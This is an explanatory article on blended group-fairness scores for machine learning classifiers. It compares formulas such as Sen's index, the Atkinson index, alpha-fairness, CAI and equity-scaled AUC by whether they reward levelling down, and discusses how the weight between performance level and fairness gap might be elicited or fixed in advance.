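The World Bank's method of breaking down a change in the index is more useful. The scale effect comes from changing every group's rate in the same proportion, and the equalisation effect comes from changes in the groups' relative rates. The index rises by 0.200 from model 1 to model 2. Scaling up both of model 1's rates to an average of 0.80 would have raised it by 0.239, so the wider gap lowered it by 0.039. A third part, the composition effect, comes from changes in the groups' sizes. For example, the index can rise because families move to cities, even if access doesn't improve in either the cities or the countryside.

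### The Atkinson index

The economist Anthony Atkinson measured inequality by how much of the average people could give up, in exchange for equality, without the overall outcome getting worse. The equally-distributed equivalent (EDE) is the single rate that would be exactly as good as the unequal rates if every group had it. For k groups of equal size,

EDE = ((m₁^(1−ε) + … + m_k^(1−ε)) / k)^(1/(1−ε))

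The parameter ε is the aversion to inequality and can be any number from 0 upwards. At ε = 1 this formula doesn't work, so the geometric mean replaces it. The Atkinson index is 1 − EDE/mean, so the EDE equals the mean times one minus the index, as in Sen's formula.

| ε | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 6 | Points for the best-off that equal one point for the worst-off, near model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
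| 0 (the mean) | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.695 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.786 | 0.693 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.772 | 0.691 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.537 | 0.726 | 0.682 | 9.7 |
| Infinity (the lowest rate) | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.640 | No limit |

Model 2 ranks first at every ε. The Atkinson index alone measures only the gap, and at ε = 1 model 1 has the better value, 0.004 compared with 0.018 for model 2.

The United Nations uses ε = 1 to adjust its Human Development Index for inequality. The EDE is a generalised mean, and a machine learning competition to detect toxic comments used the same kind of mean, though not under this name. It combined the groups' scores with a power of −5, which corresponds to ε = 6. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) uses the competition as an example when sorting fairness measures by the kind of generalised mean they take.

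Like differential fairness, the EDE compares groups by the ratio of their performances, so it hardly changes with a gap between groups that all do well. In the police face recognition test, the false positive rate was about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men, yet at ε = 1 a point gained for the women counts only 1.1 times as much as a point gained for the men. A score that sums the groups' squared errors, where lower is better, would make a point for the women count about 25 times as much, and would still penalise a loss for either group.

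### Why these formulas cannot reward levelling down

Sen's index and the EDE (for any finite ε above 0) rise when any group does better and the others stay the same, so levelling down never raises them. They also rise when performance shifts from a better-off group to a worse-off one without changing the total or reversing their order. This second property, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, makes them favour equality.

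Suppose model 2's rates changed from 0.65 and 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.80. Sen's index would rise from 0.725 to 0.80. If both rates became 0.65 instead, the index would fall to 0.65. A blended score that uses the difference between the rates as its gap, with lower scores being fairer, would improve in both cases. At α = 0.5, it would fall from 0.325 to 0.10 in the first case and to 0.175 in the second.

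Subtracting a gap doesn't cause the problem by itself. What matters is how much of it the formula subtracts. For two equal groups,

mean − c × (b − w) = (½ + c)w + (½ − c)b

For two groups, one family of formulas takes the mean of their scores and subtracts c times the gap between them. When c is 0, the result is just the mean. Sen's index sets c to ¼. When c is ½, the formula becomes maximin, because the result depends only on the worst-off group's score. Above ½, the best-off group's score has a negative coefficient, so lowering that score raises the result.

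The difference form of the blended score ranks models by w − (1 − α)b, which is the same ranking with c = 1/α − ½. As α falls from 1 towards 0, c rises from ½ without limit. The economists' formulas stop at c = ½, which is maximin, so maximin is the only point the two families share. No value of α favours equality less strongly than maximin does.

### α-fairness

Engineers use α-fairness to share capacity among the users of a network, and researchers have begun to apply it to classifiers. It adds up transformed utilities, u, which measure how well off people are:

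W = Σ u^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ ln(u) when α = 1

Here α measures aversion to inequality, like Atkinson's ε, and is not a share of the score. At α = 0 only the total matters, and as α approaches infinity the formula approaches maximin. If the utilities are the rates of equally large groups, α-fairness ranks models as the EDE does with ε = α. At α = 1, models 1, 2 and 6 score −1.20, −0.48 and −0.73, where higher is better. The square-root formula used earlier to illustrate prioritarianism is the case α = ½.

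*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) works out when maximising α-fairness leads to equal rates between groups. In its model, a decision-maker selects a fixed number of people for something like a loan. Each person has a baseline utility, and selection adds a benefit that varies from person to person. The best policy is to select the people whose selection adds most to W.

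Suppose one applicant has a baseline of 1 and would gain 0.8, and another has a baseline of 0.5 and would gain 0.5. At α = 0 the policy selects the first applicant, who gains more. At α = 1 it selects the second, because ln(1.0/0.5) = 0.69 is greater than ln(1.8/1.0) = 0.59.

Chen and colleagues assume that members of a protected group have a lower baseline. In one scenario, these members also tend to gain less from selection, perhaps because employers who interview them are less likely to hire them. At low α the policy selects a larger share of the other group, and as α rises it shifts towards the protected group. The two selection rates are equal at only one value of α, which is 0.833 if the policy selects 60% of everyone. At α = 1, a common choice in engineering, the policy typically selects a larger share of the protected group.

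In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the protected group, as a mortgage harms a borrower who can't repay it and loses the house. If the policy has to select 80% of everyone, no value of α makes the groups' selection rates equal, because selecting someone whom selection would harm never raises the α-fairness score.

The results for equal true positive rates depend on the number of places. If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, the rates are equal only when the policy selects all the qualified people and nobody else. Chen and colleagues conclude that equal true positive rates then add nothing to accuracy as a standard of fairness. If there are fewer places than qualified people, equal true positive rates generally require a lower α than equal selection rates do.

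The crossing points come from invented utilities, so 0.833 has no wider significance. More generally, α-fairness produces equality between groups only as a by-product, at some values of α and not others, whereas a blended score makes equality a goal in itself.

Wang and Chen (2026) use α-fairness to train a predictor in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*. To show why this might help, they describe a model that underestimates how much a disadvantaged group benefits from a resource. A policy that uses these predictions to equalise the groups' total benefits may give that group more than its true benefits justify. Decision-focused learning therefore trains the predictor partly on the quality of the resulting decisions. Wang and Chen minimise a combination of prediction error, the disparity in that error between groups, and regret, which is the α-fairness lost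 by acting on predictions instead of the truth.

They also introduce a version for groups, which applies the α-fairness formula first within each group and then to the groups' scores. It rises with everyone's utility, so it can't reward levelling down, but it can favour a group because of its size. Suppose 100 units are divided between a group of 10 people and a group of 40, and everyone benefits equally from each unit. At α = 1, the best allocation is 2 units per person. At α = 0.99, by Wang and Chen's solution, it is about 5 units for each member of the small group and 1.3 for each member of the large one. The group scores are sums, so the larger group counts as better off because it is larger. Above α = 2, the formula favours the larger group instead.

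### Accuracy gained against gap closed

Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, proposed a score for methods that try to make an existing classifier fairer. Conjunctive Accuracy Improvement (CAI) compares the new model with the original, or baseline:

CAIλ = λ × (baseline gap − new gap) + (1 − λ) × (new accuracy − baseline accuracy)

A positive score means an improvement. They called the weight α, but Paul and Burlina (2021), in *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations*, write it as λ. That is less confusing here because the weight works the opposite way from the one in α-intersectional fairness (IFα). A higher λ puts more weight on the gap.

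When CAI is calculated with true positive rates instead of accuracy, replacing model 1 with model 2 scores +0.025 at λ = 0.5 and −0.088 at λ = 0.75. The change counts as an improvement only when λ is below 0.56. Replacing model 2 with model 6 scores +0.043 and +0.116 at the same two values of λ, and counts as an improvement whenever λ is above 0.36.

With two equal groups, the coefficient of the best-off group's rate is (1 − 3λ)/2, so harming only that group improves the score if λ is above 1/3. With k equal groups, the limit is 1/(k + 1), or about 0.06 for sixteen groups. Paul and colleagues report results for λ = 0.5 and 0.75 as illustrations, both well above the limit.

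This has affected a published result. Paul and Burlina tested ways of making a traffic-sign classifier less sensitive to lighting. One method penalises the classifier if its predictions change when a generator alters the lighting in an image. This method reduced overall accuracy from 98.5% to 96.0%. On generated images, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 65.3% in the worst lighting and from about 87.8% to 81.0% in the best. Because the gap narrowed by 2.8 points, the method still counts as an improvement under CAI, by 0.10 points at λ = 0.5 and 1.46 at λ = 0.75.

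In other cases CAI is defensible but gives equality more weight than Sen's index does. On a set of retinal photographs, Paul and colleagues found that separate decision thresholds raised accuracy from 66.5% to 68.0% for patients whom a clinician had classed as Black, and lowered it from 77.0% to 71.5% for the others. CAI at λ = 0.5 is +2.5 points. Sen's index falls from 69.1 to 68.9, because each point for the worse-off group counts three times as much, which makes the 1.5-point gain worth 4.5 against a loss of 5.5.

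### Distance to the ideal point

Another approach is to plot each model by its performance and its fairness, and measure how far it is from a perfect model:

distance = √((1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²)

A shorter distance is better. If performance is the average rate and fairness is one minus the difference between the groups, the distances are 0.461 for model 1, 0.361 for model 2 and 0.324 for model 6. The measure correctly ranks model 2 above model 1, but it ranks model 6 above model 2.

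Han and colleagues count it as an advantage that the distance always shrinks when a model improves on performance or fairness without getting worse on the other. But this guarantee applies only to the two summary numbers, and the fairness number can improve because the best-off group did worse. With two equal groups, slightly harming the best-off group shortens the distance whenever the worst-off group's error is more than 5/3 of the best-off group's. The ratio of the two errors is 1.25 under model 1 and 7 under model 2, so only model 2 meets this condition.

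The ranking also depends on where the ideal point is. Han and colleagues put it at 1 for both quantities when they report results, but in one illustration they use the best performance that any of their models achieved. If the ideal performance were 0.80, which is model 2's average, the distances would be 0.269 for model 1 and 0.300 for model 2, so the order would reverse.

The formula has no parameter for how much equality matters, and Han and colleagues suggest a weighted generalised mean for people who have a preference. They also warn that results depend on how researchers pick one model from the many that each method can produce. When they compared four methods for reducing bias in a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, each method came first under at least one of seven ways of picking the model. To avoid picking a single model, they score each method by the area under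 its whole curve of performance against fairness.

### Equity-scaled AUC

Research on medical images often uses equity-scaled AUC. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The equity-scaled version divides the overall AUC by a number that grows as the groups' AUCs move away from it:

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC of group a|)

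*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) attributes ES-AUC to Luo and colleagues (2024). *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) still uses it, measuring fairness by how ES-AUC changes with the share of cases that the AI handles without a clinician.

Papers use the same name but define the penalty differently. *Fair-MoE* (2025) and *FairEnc* (2026) add up the groups' distances from the overall AUC. *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages those distances, and *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation across groups. In the next table, the three models' rates are treated as AUCs, and the overall AUC is assumed to be the average of the two groups' AUCs.

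| Penalty | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| Average distance, or standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.696 | 0.659 |

The version with the sum ranks model 6 above model 2. With two equal groups, the score is (w + b) / (2(1 + b − w)), and its slope with respect to b has the same sign as 1 − 2w. Lowering the best-off group's AUC therefore improves the score whenever the worst-off group's AUC is above 0.5, as it is for any model that does better than guessing for both groups. The sum also tends to grow with the number of groups, so scores by sex and by ethnicity aren't comparable.

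Averaging the distances fixes the problem for two equal groups but not in general. If four groups have AUCs of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95, lowering the last one to 0.85 raises the score from 0.744 to 0.747.

*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* prints the formula with a minus sign instead of a plus sign. Model 2 would then score 1.14, and a wider gap would raise the score, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

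A deeper problem is that the overall AUC can fall outside the range of the groups' AUCs, because it also compares ill patients in one group with healthy patients in another. Paul and colleagues describe a model that predicts who has sought treatment for mental illness, with an AUC of 0.817 for men and 0.878 for women but only 0.721 overall. The model's score is 0.575 under the version with the sum. If the AUC fell to 0.721 for both men and women and the overall AUC stayed the same, the score would rise to 0.721.

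### A different α in biometrics

The fairness discrepancy rate (FDR), which *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) introduced for systems that check people's identities, looks like a blended score but isn't one:

FDR = 1 − (α × A + (1 − α) × B)

A is the largest difference between any two groups' false match rates (how often the system accepts the wrong person). B is the largest difference in false non-match rates (how often it rejects the right person). *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) describes α and 1 − α as the levels of concern about the two kinds of error. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) applies the same formula to systems that recognise people by voice. Because both terms are gaps, α does not weigh level against gap in either paper.

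Suppose models 1 and 2 are face-matching systems, their true positive rates are the shares of genuine users they accept, and neither has a gap in false match rates between groups. At α = 0.5, model 1 scores 0.95 and model 2 scores 0.85, where a higher score means a fairer system. Model 1 scores higher at any α below 1, although it rejects more genuine users in both groups. A tenfold difference in false match rates can also have little effect on the score, since rates of 0.001 and 0.010 lower it by at most 0.009.

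### The formulas side by side

The last column refers to two groups of equal size, and to a loss for the best-off group alone.

| Formula | Inputs | Meaning of the parameter | Response to levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen's index | Mean, Gini coefficient | None | Always gets worse |
| Human Opportunity Index | Coverage, dissimilarity index | None | Always gets worse |
| EDE | Every group's rate | ε, aversion to inequality, from 0 upwards | Gets worse at any finite ε |
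| Atkinson index alone | Every group's rate | The same ε | Improves at any ε above 0 |
| α-fairness | Every person's or group's utility | α, aversion to inequality, from 0 upwards | Gets worse at any finite α |
| CAIλ | Overall accuracy, difference, baseline | λ, weight on the gap, 0 to 1 | Improves if λ is above 1/3 |
| Distance to the ideal point | Overall performance, gap | None, but the ideal point's location matters | With the ideal at 1 and 1, improves if the worst-off group's error is over 5/3 of the best-off group's |
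| ES-AUC, sum | Overall and group AUCs | None | Improves if the worst-off group's AUC is above 0.5 |
| ES-AUC, average | Overall and group AUCs | None | Gets worse, but can improve with more groups |
| Fairness discrepancy rate | Gaps in two error rates | α, concern about false matches, 0 to 1 | Improves if the loss narrows a gap that has any weight |
| IFα | Worst-off and best-off groups' errors | α, weight on the level, 0 to 1 | Improves at any α below 1 |

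## How should the weight be chosen?

The weight expresses how much a wider gap matters compared with better performance for the worst-off group, so it cannot be calculated. The clearest way to set it is to ask how much the worst-off group would have to gain to make up for a given gain by the best-off group. It is best to choose the weight before testing any models, then report whether a different weight would have changed the ranking. Surveys on health suggest that many people hold views that no weight between 0 and 1 can represent.

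### The guidance from 2023

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend three values.

| Weight | When to use it | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Errors cost some groups more than others, or data on disadvantaged groups is unreliable | Refusing financial aid to minority students; face recognition; hate speech detection |
| 0.25 | No group is much worse off and errors cost every group about the same, or the law demands similar outcomes | The four-fifths rule in employment |
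| 0.50 | Nothing specific is known about the setting | Their own experiments |

They don't derive these numbers from a survey or any other measurement, and their reasons don't favour 0.75 over 0.7 or 0.9. Yet the choice can change which model counts as fairer. In their own example, the model that is worse for both groups still counts as fairer at 0.75, and does so until the weight reaches 0.81.

The situations also overlap. A hiring program may fall under a law that requires similar outcomes, which suggests a weight of 0.25, and also have poor data on minority applicants, which suggests 0.75.

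If errors harm some groups more than others, that is a good reason to change the score, but changing α is the wrong way to do it, because the group with the highest error rate may not be the one that errors harm most. Multiplying each group's errors by the harm they cause before calculating the score would address this directly.

Unreliable data is a better argument for a high weight, though the reason given is not quite right. A high weight makes the score steadier, as the example of 16 small groups showed, but it can't make the worst-off group's own rate more certain.

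A developer considering 0.25 can only know that no group is much worse off after looking at the results, and by then it is too late to choose the weight impartially. If a law limits some ratio, checking that ratio is simpler than hoping a low α will enforce the limit. Maheshwari and colleagues themselves warn against applying the employment rule in other settings.

### Does 0.5 give the two terms equal influence?

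A term influences a ranking only to the extent that it varies between models, which depends on the data. A weight of 0.5, which Maheshwari and colleagues describe as a neutral default that gives the level and the gap equal importance, may therefore not give them equal influence on the ranking. The table applies the corrected formula to the false positive rates of the five methods in their benchmark.

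| Data | Range of the level | Range of the gap term | Weight that equalises their influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

On CelebA, setting α = 0.5 gives the gap about twice as much influence as the worst-off group's performance, but on Anxiety it gives the gap only a little over half as much. The supposedly neutral weight therefore favours the gap on one dataset and the worst-off group's performance on the other, even though both datasets appear in the same paper.

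Each term can be rescaled so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 1, but the ranking of two models then depends on which others are in the comparison. Take models 1, 2 and 5, whose worst-off and best-off groups have true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95, and 0.90 and 0.98. After rescaling, at α = 0.5, model 5 is fairer than model 1, with a score of 0.46 against 0.50. Adding a useless model that finds 5% of ill people in each group widens the range of the worst-off groups' rates from 0.40 to 0.85, and model 1 moves ahead, with 0.35 against 0.47. A developer could add such a model to make the preferred one win.

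Setting fixed ranges before the comparison avoids the problem. But dividing the terms by fixed numbers is equivalent to changing the weight, so someone still has to decide how much of the worst-off group's performance to give up for a given reduction in the gap.

### Plotting the score at every weight

Maheshwari and colleagues suggest plotting the score for all values of α, which postpones the choice and sometimes makes it unnecessary. Each model's score is a straight line from its gap term at α = 0 to its level at α = 1. Two lines cross at most once, so a list of crossing points contains the same information as the plot. Among models 1, 2 and 5, for example, model 1 has the lowest score up to α = 0.6, and model 5 has the lowest above that. Someone who is sure the weight should be above 0.6 can therefore choose model 5 without settling on an exact value.

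Here is the same exercise for false positives on CelebA, again with the corrected formula.

| Weight | Method with the lowest score | Best-off error | Worst-off error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.65 | FairGrad | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | INLP | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Above 0.70 | Adversarial training | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error rates for both the worst-off and best-off groups, but its score ranks first only at high weights. A plot of scores alone would not show this, so each group's error rate should appear next to it.

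The crossing points are also less precise than they look. If FairGrad's worst-off error were 0.38 instead of 0.39, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, INLP wouldn't come first at any weight.

The plots in the 2023 paper also need careful reading, because they seem to follow the printed formula. Maheshwari and colleagues report that on CelebA, Fair MixUp is the least unfair method at α = 0 and one of the most unfair at α = 1. With the corrected gap term, it is the most unfair method at α = 0.

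### Showing the models instead of a score

One can also drop the weight and plot each model's level against its gap. The models worth considering form a frontier, meaning that no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A weighted sum cannot select some of these models at any weight. Models 7 and 8 are new here.

| | Level | Gap term | Score | w and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
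| Model 7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6α | 0.80, 0.96 |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.3α | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Model 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.2α | 0.60, 0.84 |

Model 8 beats model 7 only when α is below 0.5, and beats model 1 only when α is above 0.8, so it never comes first. On the plot, it lies on the worse side of the straight line between the other two. A weighted sum only picks models at the corners of the frontier's outer edge.

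Other ways of combining the terms can select Model 8. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, by Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, mentions Chebyshev scalarization, which earlier researchers used to trade accuracy against fairness. In its simplest form, it scores a model by the larger of α × level and (1 − α) × gap. Model 8 has the lowest score when α is between about 0.55 and 0.67.

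It is not clear that model 8 should ever win. If there are two groups and the same one is worst-off under every model, model 7 finds 20 more of every 100 ill people in the worst-off group than model 8 does, and 12 more in the best-off group. Model 8 is on the frontier only because a narrower gap counts as an advantage in itself. It is therefore safer to remove models that are worse for every named group before plotting level against gap. A model like model 8 could still survive that check if it had a different worst-off group.

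A frontier can also show whether a better model was possible. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), Wilms and Heitz work out the best attainable combinations of a decision-maker's benefit and a fairness score, which can be a gap, the worst-off group's benefit or a prioritarian sum. They prove that the best rules set a separate threshold for each group on a person's estimated chance of success. Some of these rules accept people below the threshold, and so prefer those less likely to succeed. The frontier depends on the distribution of estimated chances in each group, not on the technique used to build the system. This makes it useful where the law requires a search for less discriminatory alternatives. But the frontier compares fairness with the decision-maker's benefit, so if the fairness score is blended, someone must choose its weight before calculating the frontier.

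Gupta and colleagues argue that people may not know which trade-off they prefer until they see how a system performs under different ones. They therefore train one network that generates the settings of a second network for any chosen balance between overall accuracy and equal accuracy across groups.

Frontiers are harder to use for comparing methods, because two methods' curves often cross. Han and colleagues instead compare the areas under the curves, and suggest counting only the part that meets a minimum standard, such as an accuracy above 0.49. This is similar to ruling out implausible weights.

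### Inferring the weight from people's choices

Few people can say what α should be, but most can say which of two models they prefer. Metric elicitation uses such choices to work out the formula behind them. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person judges classifiers by

(1 − λ) × cost of overall errors + λ × cost of the gaps between groups

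They recover the unknown weights in three stages:

1. The person compares classifiers that treat every group identically. The gaps are then zero, so the answers depend only on how bad each kind of error is.
2. Some groups get a trivial classifier that always gives the same answer. This fixes the direction of every gap, and the answers show how much each gap matters.
3. All groups except one get random guesses, and the remaining group's results vary. The only unknown left is λ, and each set of answers halves the range in which it can lie.

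They prove that the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, but only with the logarithm of the precision, so doubling the precision adds only a fixed number of questions. The method also tolerates wrong answers about models that are nearly tied.

There can still be far too many questions for a person to answer. By the paper's formula, two classes and two groups need about 550 comparisons at the precision it used, and sixteen groups need about 41,000. If every pair of groups matters equally, sixteen groups also need only about 550. The third stage alone takes about 40 comparisons.

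Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated people with randomly generated preferences, which it recovered closely. On four real datasets, the recovered formulas matched the simulated people's rankings of 100 classifiers almost exactly, and more closely than default formulas did, including one with λ fixed at 0.5. But the simulated people's preferences followed the formula that the procedure assumes, so these tests mostly check the mathematics. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* also can't supply α as it stands, because its λ weighs the gaps against overall errors, not against the worst-off group's performance.

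Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler version with ten people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They showed each person pairs of results from a cancer test and asked which they preferred. A computer chose each new pair using the earlier answers, until it had inferred a weight for true positives and one for true negatives. It then asked 15 more questions to check the weights. For nine of the ten people, the weights predicted more than 85% of these later choices.

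The weight on true positives varied widely, from 0.64 to 0.97, so one person valued finding a cancer about twice as much as clearing a healthy patient, and two others about 31 times as much. Everyone said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could confidently say how many times worse, which is a decent argument for asking about pairs. However, the study was very small, its participants were all aged 25 to 28, and it included no simpler method for comparison and no questions about groups.

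### From four answers to a weight

A blended score has only one unknown, α, so a few questions are enough to choose it. Suppose a screening test finds 60 of every 100 ill people in the worst-off group and 80 in the best-off group, and a new version would find 96 in the best-off group. One question could be whether the new version is fairer overall if it also finds more people in the worst-off group.

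| Found by the new test in the worst-off group | Answer | What it implies, with the gap as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | Yes | α is above 0.50 |
| 64 | No | α is below 0.75 |
| 66 | Yes | α is above 0.63 |
| 65 | Yes | α is above 0.69 |

The implied weights follow from the exchange rate derived earlier. When the gap is a difference, a gain of x points for the worst-off group exactly makes up for a gain of y points for the best-off group if x = (1 − α)y, so

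α = 1 − x/y

This person's tipping point is between 4 and 5 points, against a gain of 16. That puts α between 0.69 and 0.75.

Under the corrected formula for α-intersectional fairness (IFα), the same answers imply an α between 0.89 and 0.91. For example, if the worst-off group's rate rises to 0.64, the level falls by 0.04 but the gap term rises from 0.50 to 0.89, and these changes cancel out at α = 0.91. The right weight therefore depends on the formula, so a survey that used one form of the gap can't set α for another.

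Asking the person about a test with different starting rates can show which formula fits them better. With the gap as a difference and α = 0.72, a one-point gain for the best-off group always requires a 0.28-point gain for the worst-off group to keep the score from falling. Under the corrected formula with α = 0.9, the required gain is about 0.24 points near this test but 0.91 points near a test with rates of 0.90 and 0.98. If the person's answers don't become that much stricter as tests improve, they aren't using the corrected formula.

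The first question should be whether the new test is better if it still finds only 60 people in the worst-off group. Anyone who says yes thinks a gain for the best-off group is good even when nobody else benefits. No weight from 0 to 1 represents that view, so it should be scored with another formula, such as Sen's index, instead of being recorded as an α of 1.

### Do people agree with each other?

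There is little sign that people agree on fairness thresholds. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes a process in which people learn about fairness metrics, choose the ones they prefer and negotiate. No two of its 18 participants set the same thresholds for all three types of fairness it covered. Only two supported group fairness, which the study treats separately from fairness between narrower subgroups. Participants also tended to allow larger gaps between narrow subgroups than between broad groups, the opposite of what most researchers on intersectional fairness want.

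The answers also depend on what the system is for. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave each of 777 Americans one of four scenarios: health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Some participants chose between systems that were more biased but more accurate and ones that were less biased but less accurate. In hiring, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that didn't favour them but was highly inaccurate. Preferences varied strongly with the scenario. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a formula learned in one application can be used in another if the expert believes that the context and trade-offs are the same, but these results indicate that this condition is hard to meet.

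Bosri and colleagues also found that people saw unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy. Any method that asks people to trade fairness against accuracy may therefore lead them to count the same harm twice.

Different people's views can be combined mathematically. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) asked 75 people to rate the fairness of predictions about matches between organ donors and recipients on a seven-point scale, and used the ratings to learn one set of weights for three definitions of fairness. For α, a simpler method is to take the median of people's choices. Given any two models, each person prefers the one with the better level if their α is above the point where the two scores cross, and the other if it is below. The median α is always on the majority's side of that point, so it picks the model that most people prefer. However, a majority can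 outvote the group that a model serves worst.

### What studies of health and tax suggest

Health economists have asked members of the public a similar question. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) and *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) used nearly the same design. Programme A gives the richest fifth of people seven more years of healthy life and the poorest fifth three. Programme B gives the richest fifth three more years and the poorest fifth eight. Over seven questions, the researchers gradually reduce the poorest group's gain under programme B and note when each person switches from choosing B to choosing A.

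If h is the gain for the poorest that makes the two programmes equally good, a blended score with the gap as a difference gives

α = (1 + h)/4

| Type of respondent | h | Implied α | US | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rich | Above 7 | Above 2 | 33% | 16% |
| Maximises total health | 7 | 2 | 1% | 3% |
| Gives extra weight to the poorest | 3 to 7 | 1 to 2 | 21% | 51% |
| Maximin | 3 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
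| Strict egalitarian | Below 3 | Below 1 | 41% | 27% |

On this reading, 55% of the American respondents and 69% of the English ones fall outside the scale from 0 to 1. The median American was indifferent at h = 3.5, which implies an α of 1.125. These respondents did care about inequality. The median respondent in each country valued a year of health for the poorest fifth six to seven times as much as a year for the richest fifth, but still considered a gain for the richest an improvement.

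Atkinson's formula can express that view. Its parameter ε measures aversion to inequality, and the median was 9.1 in the US and 10.95 in England. Robson and colleagues show how the value of ε can decide between policies. For bowel cancer screening, a reminder sent to everyone added 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, and one aimed at poorer areas added 3,850. The targeted reminder ranks higher once ε is above 8, so it is the preferred policy at the English median. Robson and colleagues report this threshold as well as the preferred policy, which is good practice for α too.

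These medians are less reliable than they look. In the US, 30% of respondents always chose programme A, 35% always chose B, and only 8% were in the same category as the median. The analysis had already excluded more than half of the original 965 respondents because their answers were inconsistent. An earlier English study had found an ε of 28.9. Robson and colleagues suggest that its face-to-face interviews, finer answer categories and lack of a video encouraging people to think slowly may have produced more extreme answers. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* found that people may prefer to concentrate health benefits on a few recipients when the benefit to each is very large, and questions whether one number can describe such views.

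Economists have also inferred ε from taxes. If a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare, then

ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

A tax system that takes 25% of a person's income, and 40% of the last pound they earn, implies an ε of about 1.8. This value partly reflects how much less an extra pound matters to a richer person, and there is no obvious equivalent of that effect for a true positive rate.

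Neither value carries over easily to classifiers, though the design of the health surveys is worth borrowing. The extra weight on the worst-off group is (b/w)^ε. With healthy lives of 58 and 72 years, the American median of 9.1 gives a weight of about 7. For model 2, with rates of 0.65 and 0.95, the same ε gives a weight of about 32, while the tax figure gives about 2.

### Settling the weight in advance

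Maheshwari and colleagues admit that practitioners can abuse the freedom to set α, and hope to find a way to validate the choice without access to the data or the model. In the CelebA results, each of three methods comes first at some weight, so a developer who had already built one of them could easily choose a weight that favored it and describe the setting in a way that justified the choice.

The simplest safeguard is for someone other than the developer to fix the weight before anyone sees the test results. It could be a regulator, or a panel drawn from the groups that the system affects. Fixing α alone isn't enough, because other choices can change the winner as well. The advance record should also state:

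- which groups count, and how many cases each needs
- which rate measures performance, and how costly each error is
- which formula measures the gap, and any fixed ranges for rescaling
- what happens if two models are too close to separate.

A regulator would do better to state the exchange rate between the groups' gains than the weight α. The public can debate a rule such as "a ten-point gain for the best-off group must come with at least a three-point gain for the worst-off," and the rule means the same thing whichever formula the developer uses.

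Some would choose the weight on principle. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues from Rawls that trade-offs between fairness measures, and between fairness and accuracy, should favor whatever most improves the welfare of the worst-off. In a blended score this means an α of 1, which leaves a developer little room to pick a convenient number. But "worst-off" here refers to the people with the worst lives, including those of low socio-economic status, so someone still has to decide which groups qualify.

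Choosing the weight in advance conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' point that people may need to see results before they know what they want. Using invented models can resolve most of this conflict. A panel can compare pairs of them that cover the likely range of results, as in the screening questions above, without knowing which developer would benefit from its answers. If the panel's members disagree on a weight, they can set a range, such as 0.7 to 0.9. Their disagreement doesn't matter if the same model ranks first throughout that range. If the top model changes within the range, the score doesn't settle the choice, and the panel should look at each group's rates and decide between the models directly.
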